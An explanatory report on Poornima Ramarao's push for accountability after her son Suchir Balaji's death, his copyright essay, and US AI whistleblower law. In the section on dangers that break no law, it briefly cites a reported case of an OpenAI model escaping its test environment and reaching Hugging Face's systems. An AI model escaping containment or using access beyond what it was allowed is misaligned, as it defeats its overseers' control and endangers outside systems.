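# Poornima Ramarao's calls for OpenAI accountability and AI whistleblower protections

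## Ramarao's public demands and OpenAI's statements on her son's death

Poornima Ramarao, also known as Poornima Rao, is a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area and the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In October 2024, Balaji argued that training ChatGPT on copyrighted material was probably not fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. He died the following month, aged 26. Ramarao has since pressed the police, the FBI, state officials, Congress and California voters to act, both over his death and over the conduct of OpenAI and other AI companies.

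The San Francisco medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and the city's police found no evidence of foul play. Both offices confirmed these findings in February 2025. Ramarao and her husband, Balaji Ramamurthy, reject the ruling and believe someone killed their son. No public evidence ties OpenAI to the death. American Kahani's *Was Suchir Balaji Killed?*, an opinion piece that takes Ramarao's side throughout, concedes this. NRI Pulse's *Parents Intensify Fight Over OpenAI Whistleblower Suchir Balaji's Death* (2026) adds that no authority has publicly linked his criticism of the company to his death.

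### Balaji's job and the Times lawsuit

OpenAI was Balaji's first job after university. He stayed four years and helped gather the training data (the text and other material from which an AI model learns) for GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT. Friends told Fortune magazine that he slowly soured on the company, complaining that it cared too much about selling software and too little about research (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025, *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*). They did not remember him raising copyright. He left in August 2024, and two months later he gave an interview to The New York Times and posted an essay on fair use. His parents had not known he planned to speak out.

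The Times was already suing OpenAI, alleging that the company had used millions of its articles without permission to train its models. On 18 November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers named Balaji in a court filing on which much of the later suspicion rests. The filing listed him among people with "unique and relevant documents", according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblower's death fuels 'conspiracy theory' boosted by Elon Musk, Tucker Carlson* (2025), a reprint of a Mercury News report. Ramarao calls him a "custodian witness", meaning someone who holds documents relevant to a case. Other accounts give him a larger role, including Mac Ghlionn's *My son was murdered after whistleblowing on OpenAI*, a September 2025 Spectator opinion column that calls him a "key witness" whose evidence could have been catastrophic for the company.

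The filing does not support that claim, because it names people who may have useful documents but does not show what those documents contain. Balaji was reportedly willing to testify, but the intellectual property lawyer Bradley Hulbert told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the Times would probably have used his testimony "for color" in front of a jury.

Most coverage also calls Balaji a whistleblower, which fits the everyday meaning of an insider who speaks out about wrongdoing. The legal meaning is narrower, covering only people whose reports meet a statute's conditions for protection from retaliation, which is punishment by an employer, such as dismissal or a lawsuit. The everyday label doesn't establish whether any statute would have covered Balaji. Garfinkle and Schwartz note that some people dispute the label because he revealed no inside information that the public did not already have.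 Daren Firestone, a lawyer who works with whistleblowers, told them that he advises clients to stay anonymous and use official channels such as government tip lines. Balaji went to a newspaper under his own name.

### What Ramarao has asked for, and of whom

Ramarao made her first formal demand to the city in mid-December 2024, when her lawyers wrote to the police department, the medical examiner and the city administrator asking for a criminal investigation. The family says it never received a formal reply. According to its later lawsuit, police officials told the lawyers informally that detectives had briefly reopened the case and closed it again. The police told Fortune that the case had been open all along.

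Ramarao had stopped relying on the city by 29 December, when she posted on X that her son's death was a murder that the authorities had declared a suicide, and demanded an FBI investigation. The post drew nearly three million views. In January she told the public broadcaster KQED that the family wanted "an unbiased investigation" by the FBI. She could still be cautious at that stage, saying in KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower want outside investigation of their son's death*, "Let them investigate and bring it out, rather than speculating about something". By 28 January, when the community magazine India Currents interviewed the parents, they were also calling on Governor Gavin Newsom and the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in, and were trying to reach the Trump administration.

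On 31 January 2025 the parents sued for the records of the investigation. In their petition, quoted in KTVU's *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower sue San Francisco over son's unexpected death*, they accused the city of breaking public records law and said the family had been "stymied at every turn". Ramarao took the city's silence as proof of guilt. If the finding was sound, she asked KQED, "why would they hold on to the report?" Their lawyer, Kevin Rooney, a former prosecutor, also believed the death was a homicide, but his complaint about the records was narrower and easier to defend. The city had first said the investigation was closed, without releasing a report, and then said it could not release one because the investigation was open. Rooney accepted that investigators have good reasons to keep some details private, but he thought they owed the family at least a general account of what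 they were doing.

On 14 February, two weeks after the suit, the police and the medical examiner released a four-page joint response and a 13-page report. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) reported in *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide* that the medical examiner found nothing to support any conclusion other than suicide. The police, who said they had investigated independently, found "insufficient evidence" of a homicide and closed the case. Ramarao had inferred a cover-up because the city was withholding the report, and the release removed that reason. The parents did not receive everything they had asked for and continued to seek further records.

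Her demands widened in the second half of 2025. In September the parents sued the company that managed their son's apartment building, accusing it of concealing evidence and obstructing the inquiry. The same month Ramarao was due to join a Capitol Hill briefing on whistleblower law, after the advocacy group Whistleblowers of America approached her. In December she filed a California ballot measure that would limit OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, under which a nonprofit foundation controls and partly owns a for-profit company.

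In January 2026, the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, published an investigation in which its reporters compared the family's private reports with police footage and building records. They concluded that the records did not support many of the family's central claims. This account comes from Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the Standard's work, so it is more reliable for the overall conclusion than for the details.

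Ramarao still disputed the suicide ruling in May 2026, when she told a local television station that her aim was "proving that it was a homicide, first and foremost". The parents' immediate request was more modest. Wang (2026) reported in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling* that they wanted the official ruling changed from suicide to a neutral or undetermined category. That change would not require a finding that anyone committed a crime. They also asked for protection for whistleblowers and court witnesses, and planned to meet policymakers in Washington.

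None of the authorities she has addressed is known to have changed its position. The official conclusion still stood in late May 2026, and no later report up to December 2026 appears to mention a reopened police case, a new ruling on the death or a judgment in the records suit. An FBI spokesperson told Fortune in early 2025 that the bureau could neither confirm nor deny that an investigation existed, and no federal inquiry has become public.

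### Her changing view of OpenAI's responsibility

Ramarao did not accuse OpenAI at first, telling Business Insider in December 2024 that the family was not "pointing fingers" at the company. Her post of 29 December alleged that her son had been murdered and that the authorities' finding was false, but it did not accuse OpenAI. NDTV's *Didn't Recognise Him* reported that, around the same time, she complained in an interview with Mario Nawfal, an influencer on X, that the company had never acknowledged her son's work on ChatGPT. John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who had recruited Balaji, called his contributions "essential" in a tribute, but Schulman had left the company by then.

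The change came in mid-January 2025 on the online programme of Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News host. Carlson remarked that Ramarao's son had accused OpenAI of crimes and was dead a month later. "That's not just it", she answered, and brought up the Times filing. In The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, she says that Balaji "had the documents against OpenAI", gives the dates of the filing and of his return from a holiday, then says, "They have attacked him and killed him."

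She does not say in that passage who "they" are. American Kahani later printed the two remarks side by side without the dates between them, which makes the accusation against the company sound more direct than it was. Even so, her remarks clearly implicate the company, because the documents are her explanation of why he died. Carlson's producers made the implication more explicit in their title for the episode of The Tucker Carlson Show, *Mother of Likely Murdered OpenAI Whistleblower Reveals All*, and the rest of the title mentions her call for an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

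Two weeks later she told India Currents that she wanted a death sentence for the killer and life in prison for "the one who ordered him to be killed". She had gone from calling the death unexplained to alleging that someone ordered it, though she still named no one. By September 2025, when she told Mac Ghlionn what justice would mean, she wanted the death classified as a homicide, everyone involved held accountable, the Times to win its copyright suit against OpenAI, and Altman to "lose his position". The suit is a separate legal matter, and its outcome will not establish how Balaji died. It was still pending according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026), and Altman still runs OpenAI.

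Nothing in the public record explains this shift. The official finding of February 2025 went against her, and no authority has named a suspect. Her audience, however, did change. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left in 2018 and now runs a competitor, replied to her December post, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." After the Carlson interview, he reposted a claim that Balaji was murdered, along with a clip of Ramarao talking about Altman. During the interview, Carlson picked up his phone and said he was texting Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley. Within a day of the programme, Khanna asked for "a full and transparent investigation" and said he trusted that federal law enforcement would conduct one.

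Khanna wanted an inquiry and left its result open, while Musk put forward a conclusion. Musk also had a stake, since he was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Ramarao and her husband attended the trial of Musk's case in Oakland in 2026. She told Wang, "We wanted to support Mr. Musk", and said they also wanted to draw attention to their son. Nolan Higdon, a lecturer who studies propaganda, told the Mercury News that podcasters and influencers can earn money from stories of murder and cover-up.

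### What OpenAI and Altman have said

In its first statement, posted on X in December 2024, OpenAI said it was devastated by the news of Balaji's death and had offered his family its full support. According to the text KTVU published, the company said it first learned of his concerns from the Times article, had no record of further interaction with him, and respected "his and others' right to share views freely".

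The claim about when OpenAI learned of his concerns conflicts with Ramarao's account. She told Mac Ghlionn that the company sidelined her son after he objected to its methods, and that he did no research in his last months there. Both accounts could be true if he complained inside the company about its commercial direction, as his friends remember, and raised the copyright argument only later. Neither side appears to have published anything that would settle the question.

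On 16 January 2025, two days after the Carlson interview, OpenAI posted that it had contacted the San Francisco police to offer help if needed. It called Balaji "a valued member of the team". In a statement that month, the company described law enforcement as "the right authorities in this situation".

Altman first spoke publicly about the death on 10 September 2025, when he too appeared on Carlson's programme (Business Today, 2025). Carlson asked whether he thought Balaji had killed himself. Altman said he had spent a lot of time reading about the case and that "it looks like a suicide to me". NDTV reported that he called the death a great tragedy and said Balaji "was like a friend". Carlson replied that he thought Balaji was "definitely murdered" and put several of Ramarao's objections to him. Altman kept to the official finding and said he had not done many interviews in which someone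 accused him of murder. Musk posted "He was murdered" within hours. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) covered the exchange for Fortune in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*.

These replies address the accusation directly. Altman accepts the official finding, and Mac Ghlionn records that the company strongly denies any theory of murder. The replies also partly meet the demand for an investigation, since OpenAI offered to help the police, though it did not join the call for the FBI to investigate. OpenAI could not have released the records that Ramarao sued for, because they belong to the city. On whistleblowers, the company said only that it respects the right to share views, which does not commit it to any action if an employee faces retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. Its statements on the death do not mention the restructuring.

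## Balaji's essay and interview, and how his mother presents them

Balaji published his copyright essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024), on his personal website on 23 October 2024, the same day The New York Times ran its interview with him. He started from the fact that training a model involves copying the works it learns from, even if the model rarely reproduces them. A developer that copies without permission needs a legal defence, and OpenAI relies on fair use. The Copyright Act of 1976 lists four factors for courts to weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. Balaji applied them to ChatGPT, beginning with market effect and purpose, which he thought usually matter most.

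### Market harm and purpose

OpenAI does not disclose what data it trains ChatGPT on, so Balaji relied on outside evidence of harm. One study found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release. People also posted fewer questions, and those who still asked had older accounts, which suggests that newcomers were staying away. Shares of Chegg, a homework-help company, fell 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Balaji noted that the same study found no similar decline on Reddit, and he did not claim that ChatGPT had been trained on Stack Overflow or Chegg.

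He also counted lost licence fees as market harm. OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed deals to train on material from publishers and websites, including News Corp and Reddit. He reasoned that because a market for licences exists, a developer that trains without a licence deprives the owner of income. In *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann*, the law professor Matthew Sag calls this kind of argument circular when the use does not pass on an author's expression. An owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one. Sag also notes that courts have rejected the argument.

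Market harm alone does not rule out fair use. A hostile review can lawfully quote a book even if it ruins the book's sales, because the review does not replace the book. Balaji traced this distinction from *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case about a copied biography of George Washington, to the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision. Under *Warhol*, a commercial use that shares the original's purpose will probably count against fair use unless the copier has another justification.

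Balaji thought it "pretty obvious" that ChatGPT harms markets mostly by producing substitutes. His example was a programmer who wants to know why a computer gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. ChatGPT and Stack Overflow both explain it in different words, and a reader who has one explanation has little need for the other.

The example shows a gap in the argument, though. How computers store decimals is a fact, and anyone may explain a fact in their own words, even if an earlier writer loses readers as a result. Balaji himself quoted the appeals court ruling that allowed Google to scan books for its search service, in which the judges asked whether Google's snippets could replace "the protected aspects of the originals". His traffic figures do not separate readers who went to ChatGPT for facts from readers who got someone else's protected writing there.

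### The amount taken, measured in bits

Balaji discussed the nature of the works only briefly. Copyright protects creative writing more strongly than factual writing, but it covers most of the internet to some degree, so he did not expect this factor to help OpenAI much.

The amount taken was harder to judge. Developers copy whole works to train a model, which weighs against fair use, but ChatGPT almost never repeats a work, which could weigh in favour if a court looks at the output instead. Balaji thought counting only exact repetition was too generous, because copyright also protects an author's creative choices. Otherwise a copier could escape liability by making small changes. He used information theory, the mathematics of measuring information, to estimate how much of the training data survives in ChatGPT's answers.

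Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight is three bits. Entropy is the average information per character in a text, and it is higher when the next character is harder to predict. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Letters chosen at random from the alphabet, all equally likely, would have about 4.7.

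Balaji's calculation compares the training data, X, with the model's output, Y. It uses three quantities:

- H(X) is the entropy of the training data.
- H(Y|X) is the entropy of the output given the training data, meaning the randomness left in the answers of a model that has already learned from a particular dataset.
- H(Y) is the overall entropy of the output, across models trained on every possible dataset.

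Subtracting H(Y|X) from H(Y) gives the mutual information, which is the information that the output shares with the training data. Dividing that by H(X) gives the relative mutual information, the share of the original's information found in the output:

relative mutual information = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(X)

Researchers can usually estimate H(Y|X) from a model's answers, but nobody can train a model on every possible dataset to find H(Y). Balaji therefore assumed that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). He thought this reasonable because a model that fits its data perfectly has the same entropy as the data, while a model that fits badly may add noise. Putting H(X) in place of H(Y) then gives a minimum:

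relative mutual information ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

Balaji's figure for English is 0.95 bits per character, the middle of Shannon's range. If a chatbot's answers have 0.19 bits per character, dividing 0.19 by 0.95 gives 0.2, so the share is at least 80%. That minimum depends on the figure for English. It would be about 68% with Shannon's lowest estimate and about 85% with his highest.

Balaji illustrated the idea with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which he trained further on some of Shakespeare's works. After one pass through the text, the model continued the prompt "First Citizen:" with new but incoherent lines. After ten, it reproduced the beginning of *Coriolanus*. After five, it mixed memorised passages with new ones, and his measure quantifies that kind of mixture.

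ChatGPT's answers have low entropy mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards answers people prefer. This stage is partly meant to reduce false statements, which often come from randomness in how the model picks words. From a few sample answers, Balaji estimated that 73% to 94% of the output corresponded to information in the training data. If English has 0.95 bits of entropy per character, the answers had about 0.26 to 0.06.

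Balaji cautioned that the estimate could be too high if the later training also pushed H(Y) below H(X). He called the whole analysis "pretty rough" and an exact measurement an open research question, but he was more confident that the amount was not trivial. He concluded that none of the four factors seemed to favour ChatGPT.

### Whether the measure separates facts from expression

His caveats leave out a legal problem, which is that his formula doesn't distinguish facts from the way an author expresses them. Copyright protects only the expression. The Supreme Court set out this rule in its 1991 *Feist* decision, which Edward Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, cited in written answers to the US Senate. If a user asks for the capital of France, ChatGPT will answer "Paris" almost every time. H(Y|X) is then close to zero and the formula gives a share close to 100%, although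 no author owns the answer.

The assumption about H(Y) is part of the problem. A model trained on almost any large collection of text would also answer "Paris", so H(Y) is close to zero too, and the output shares very little information with any particular dataset. An exact calculation would therefore exclude facts that every dataset contains, but it would still count a fact that appeared in only one newspaper, and copyright does not protect that fact either.

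Balaji defined his measure as a share of the original's information, which is close to the legal question, but he reported the ChatGPT figures as a share of the output's information. The two shares are equal only if the original and the output contain the same amount of information. A short answer from ChatGPT cannot contain 73% of the information in its entire training data. The figures also don't show how much came from any one author's work, which a court would need to know.

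The argument is stronger for creative material. Balaji noticed that ChatGPT produced its jokes with almost no randomness and concluded that it had memorised them. A joke's wording can be expression, so copying it could matter legally. But a predictable joke is only a reason to look for a source, and finding one would be better evidence of copying.

Legal scholars disagree about what models take from their training data. Sag (2024), in *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, argues that training is generally a "non-expressive use" and likely to be fair, as long as the model does not communicate the original expression to new audiences. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, disputes the claim that models learn only information that copyright doesn't protect. Balaji's percentages can't resolve this disagreement because each combines facts and expression in one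 number.

### The Times interview and the lawyers' criticism

Balaji was much blunter with the Times. He said he had gone into AI because he thought it could help cure diseases and stop ageing. Futurism reported that he saw the early collection of training data as research, and he said that for research "you can, generally speaking, train on any data". His feelings began to change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the research became a commercial product.

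He told the newspaper that AI companies were destroying the commercial viability of the people and businesses whose work they had used. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he said, which Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* also quoted. He added, "The only way out of all this is regulation." The essay contains no call for regulation. When he shared it on X, he wrote that he did not want people to read it as a critique of ChatGPT or OpenAI as such, because the issue was much broader than one product or company. He ends the essay with a similar point, that its arguments could apply to many generative AI products.

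The Times also quoted two legal experts. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford University, disagreed that generative AI services violate copyright law. Bradley Hulbert, the intellectual property lawyer who later commented on Balaji's likely testimony, said it was time for Congress to step in. After Balaji's death, Hulbert criticized the essay more harshly to Garfinkle and Schwartz, calling it "the argument of a really smart non-lawyer who read up on the subject". Another intellectual property lawyer, who asked not to be named, told them that Balaji's analysis "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". Neither lawyer identified a particular mistake in the published remarks, so their criticisms are hard to check against the essay. A lawyer could, for example, fault the essay for failing to separate facts from expression.

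### What Ramarao says her son believed

Ramarao told Business Insider in December 2024 that her son felt AI was "a harm to humanity". She repeated the phrase to Tucker Carlson in January, this time about AI "currently without any regulation". The Times interview partly supports her. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Balaji had decided that chatbots like ChatGPT did more harm than good, and he wanted regulation. But the harms he described were mostly economic, and he worried about "the internet ecosystem as a whole".

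The essay gives her less support. It has no warning about humanity, and in it Balaji declined to call the damage to Stack Overflow and Chegg "a bad thing". In late October he gave another interview, which the Associated Press drew on after his death. O'Brien (2024) reports in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26* that he had a "bag of issues" with OpenAI, including the false information its products produced. He had chosen copyright because it was "actually possible to do something about".

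Balaji had not given up on AI either. Friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that he was working on a new project, probably about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most tasks. John Schulman, who had recruited him, recalled that Balaji doubted such systems were as close as OpenAI believed. Ramarao likewise told Carlson that her son planned to start a company focused on ethical AI. In 2025 she also quoted a line from his journal, "I have to somehow stop it". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblower’s mother criticizes Sam Altman over for-profit shift* described the line as a reference to the dangers of AI developed for profit. That interpretation is based on the excerpts she chose to share.

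Ramarao's claim that Balaji held documents against OpenAI has some basis in the court filing of 18 November 2024. O'Brien reports that the Times's lawyers thought his documents might support their allegation of willful infringement. Lawyers for a group of authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sought his records in a separate case. Balaji had not given sworn testimony before he died.

ThePrint's *Suchir Balaji had ‘documents implicating OpenAI, lost his life for a cause’* (2025) reports on the Carlson interview, in which Ramarao says Balaji had documents implicating the company in wrongdoing and was preparing to sue. Only her recollection supports either statement. Balaji told the Associated Press that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases, which is different from bringing one himself.

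What he published contained no such evidence. He had helped gather the training data for GPT-4, yet he wrote in the essay that ChatGPT's training data was "not publicly known" and based his argument on published studies, public licensing deals and his own tests. Garfinkle and Schwartz likewise found that he disclosed no new inside information.

On 31 December 2024 Ramarao rejected the label that most of the press had given her son. "It is wrong to call my son a whistle-blower against OpenAI", she told Kanwal (2024) in *Suchir Balaji’s Mother Explains The Revelations He Was About To Make*, adding that he was only saying that the AI model was harmful. His remark on X about not criticising OpenAI as such partly supports her claim. But in his interview he contradicted it by accusing the company of breaking the law and giving this as a reason to leave. *Generative AI’s Continuing Copyright Problems*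 (Marcus, 2024) is further evidence against her claim. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, spoke to Balaji by video in early November and recalled that he was concerned about "OpenAI and copyright".

Ramarao soon described him differently. Two weeks after speaking to Kanwal, she told Carlson about the documents against OpenAI. In her 2025 statement, she wrote that he "went against OpenAI and lost his life".

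Her accounts also differ on whether he complained inside the company. According to ThePrint, she said in January 2025 that he worried about copyright but hesitated to raise it at work because he feared how managers would react. This is consistent with OpenAI's account of when it learned of his concerns. It is harder to reconcile with her claim eight months later that the company sidelined him for objecting to its methods, and it does not support the idea that OpenAI punished him over copyright.

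### OpenAI's defence and the courts since 2024

OpenAI responded to the interview in a statement to the Times, which Gizmodo also published. The company said that its models learned from publicly available material, that fair use and similar principles covered this, and that the approach was fair to creators and necessary for American competitiveness. The statement does not address Balaji's points about substitutes or licences. The material's public availability also does little to show that using it was legal, since copyright still covers an article that anyone can read online.

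OpenAI has argued its position more fully in the Times lawsuit. It contends that training resembles reading and research, that the numbers inside a model are not stored copies, and that the Times is trying to control facts and ideas (*Inference Time for Copyright Law*, a law review article, summarises the argument). Balaji's measure is weakest on the last point, because it counts facts as part of what ChatGPT takes. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* that OpenAI blamed a "rare bug" for the articles ChatGPT had reproduced word for word. In March 2025 the company also told the US government that Chinese developers probably had access to the same data already, so stricter rules would put American labs at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2025). This policy argument has no obvious place among the four factors.

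Balaji died before the first major US rulings on fair use and generative AI. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on book authors' claims, and both sided with the AI company on training. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, held that training was fair use and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Copyhype's blog post *Not that kind of transformation* (2025) objects that a use is transformative in copyright law only if it relates back to the original work, however impressive the technology. Balaji read *Warhol* similarly, focusing on the purpose of the copying rather than the novelty of the product. But Alsup refused to extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic kept in a central library, and he sent that claim to trial. Anthropic then settled it for $1.5 billion, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI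 Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

Vince Chhabria, the judge in a case against Meta, also called the training highly transformative but was more worried about the market, especially that AI could flood it with competing works. This is close to Balaji's argument about substitutes. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced good enough evidence of harm, but he said that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither judge would count lost fees for AI training as market harm, which went against Balaji's licensing argument. Lee told a Senate subcommittee that July that federal judges sharply disagreed on the question.

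In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a competing search tool on them. The facts resemble Balaji's central complaint, which he described to the Associated Press as "training on people's data and then competing with them in the marketplace". But according to The Rio Times, the court distinguished the ROSS tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle whether training ChatGPT was fair use.

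The Times case was still pending before a federal court in New York in November 2026. None of these three rulings binds that court, but it must follow the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision and the appeals court's ruling on Google's book scanning, both of which Balaji quoted in his essay.

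## Her call for whistleblower protections, tested against the law

Most whistleblower statutes require only reasonable grounds for a report, so Balaji could legally count as a whistleblower even if he was wrong about copyright. The conditions that are harder to meet concern who made the report, what it was about and who received it. Ramarao has called for better protection but has not said how she would change any of these conditions.

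### What she has asked for, and what others ask in her son's name

In December 2024 Ramarao called for a discussion of how vulnerable whistleblowers are. On 20 February 2025 she appeared on a Whistleblower Network News podcast hosted by Jane Turner, a former FBI agent and whistleblower. The episode summary, *Poornima Ramarao* (Turner, 2025), lists among the topics why she hopes her son's death will lead to better protections for AI whistleblowers. Seven weeks before the podcast, she had still rejected the label "whistleblower" for him.

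She has also said that her son should have stayed anonymous and acted with others. A worker can take both precautions without a new law. In May 2026 she and her husband asked for protection for whistleblowers and court witnesses. None of these statements names a statute to amend, a kind of report to protect or a penalty for employers.

Advocacy groups have been more specific. The National Whistleblower Center set up a form for writing to Congress about AI whistleblowers, and Turner, who sits on its board, promoted the form alongside the interview. The campaign is the center's, not Ramarao's. *Death of OpenAI Whistleblower Increases Scrutiny of AI Whistleblower Protections* (Schweller, 2025) linked Balaji's death to an existing dispute over OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, which other insiders had complained about to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

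A petition to rename SB 53, the California law on large AI developers, has a closer link to the family. *Rename SB 53 as the Suchir Balaji Whistleblower Act* appeared on Change.org on 4 October 2025. It begins "My son, Suchir Balaji", which suggests that one of his parents wrote it, but it is unsigned and either could have. Ramarao therefore probably supports the renaming, though the petition is weaker evidence than a statement under her own name.

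Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 five days before the petition appeared, so lawmakers would have had to pass another bill to rename it. Ash Kalra is the only one of the six officials listed in the petition as decision makers who sits in the state legislature. The author calls the renaming a "symbolic gesture" and does not ask to change the law's contents. The author also describes SB 53 as protecting people who expose "fraudulent and unethical activities", but the law's actual protection is far narrower.

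### Dangers that break no law

Many US whistleblower laws protect workers who report that an employer has broken the law. Advocates for AI workers object that an AI system can be dangerous even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government.

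No single federal statute covers whistleblowers at private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to publicly traded companies and certain subsidiaries, and OpenAI was privately held when Balaji worked there. The act also covers only particular kinds of misconduct, such as fraud, according to the National Law Review.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. New York also protects employees who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research group LawAI.

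Contracts can also keep insiders quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. In June that year, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) cites OpenAI's statement that it had already released all current and former employees from promises not to criticise it in May. Balaji left in August and spoke out in October, so on OpenAI's account he could criticise the company without losing his equity.

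The gap that advocates describe was not Balaji's main problem, however. He believed that OpenAI was violating an existing federal law, the Copyright Act.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of the gap for AI workers in California. It applies to developers, including OpenAI, that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strongest whistleblower protections are for a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death that results from losing control of a model.

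A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53's own rules, which require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

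- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

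An employee who faces retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. The state can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, but LawAI doubts that this would deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

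LawAI welcomes the protection for warnings about dangers that involve no lawbreaking, but considers the threshold too high and too hard to calculate. A danger to 49 people would apparently not meet it. It is also unclear how many employees count as "covered", since a court could include most security staff or only a small safety team.

Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to a California Legislature analysis, although a panel convened by Newsom had recommended protecting them. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* links the bill's narrow scope to late bargaining with industry. The general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group if they report a breach of SB 53.

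### What the federal bill would add

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever the size of the employer or its models.

The U.S. Senate text protects workers who report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also protects those who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The text sets no minimum number of deaths, and a worker's reasonable belief is enough even if it turns out to be wrong.

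Workers could take their reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, Congress, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to act. The bill would also protect people who testify or assist in government cases and congressional investigations.

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

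The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action as of June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the health and labor committee's chairman in support of the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). No report up to early December 2026 appears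 to show that the amendment was adopted or that the original whistleblower bill passed.

Two House members, one from each party, have also published a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower protections. The draft would restrict some state AI regulation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Whether these laws would have protected Balaji

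Only California's general law was in force when Balaji spoke to The New York Times in October 2024. The table applies the main conditions of all three texts to his case, as if SB 53 and the federal bill had already been law.

| Condition | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers someone in his position | Yes as an employee; unclear after he left | Probably not | Yes |
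| Covers a copyright complaint | Yes, with reasonable cause | No | Yes, with reasonable belief |
| Covers a report to a newspaper | No | No | No |

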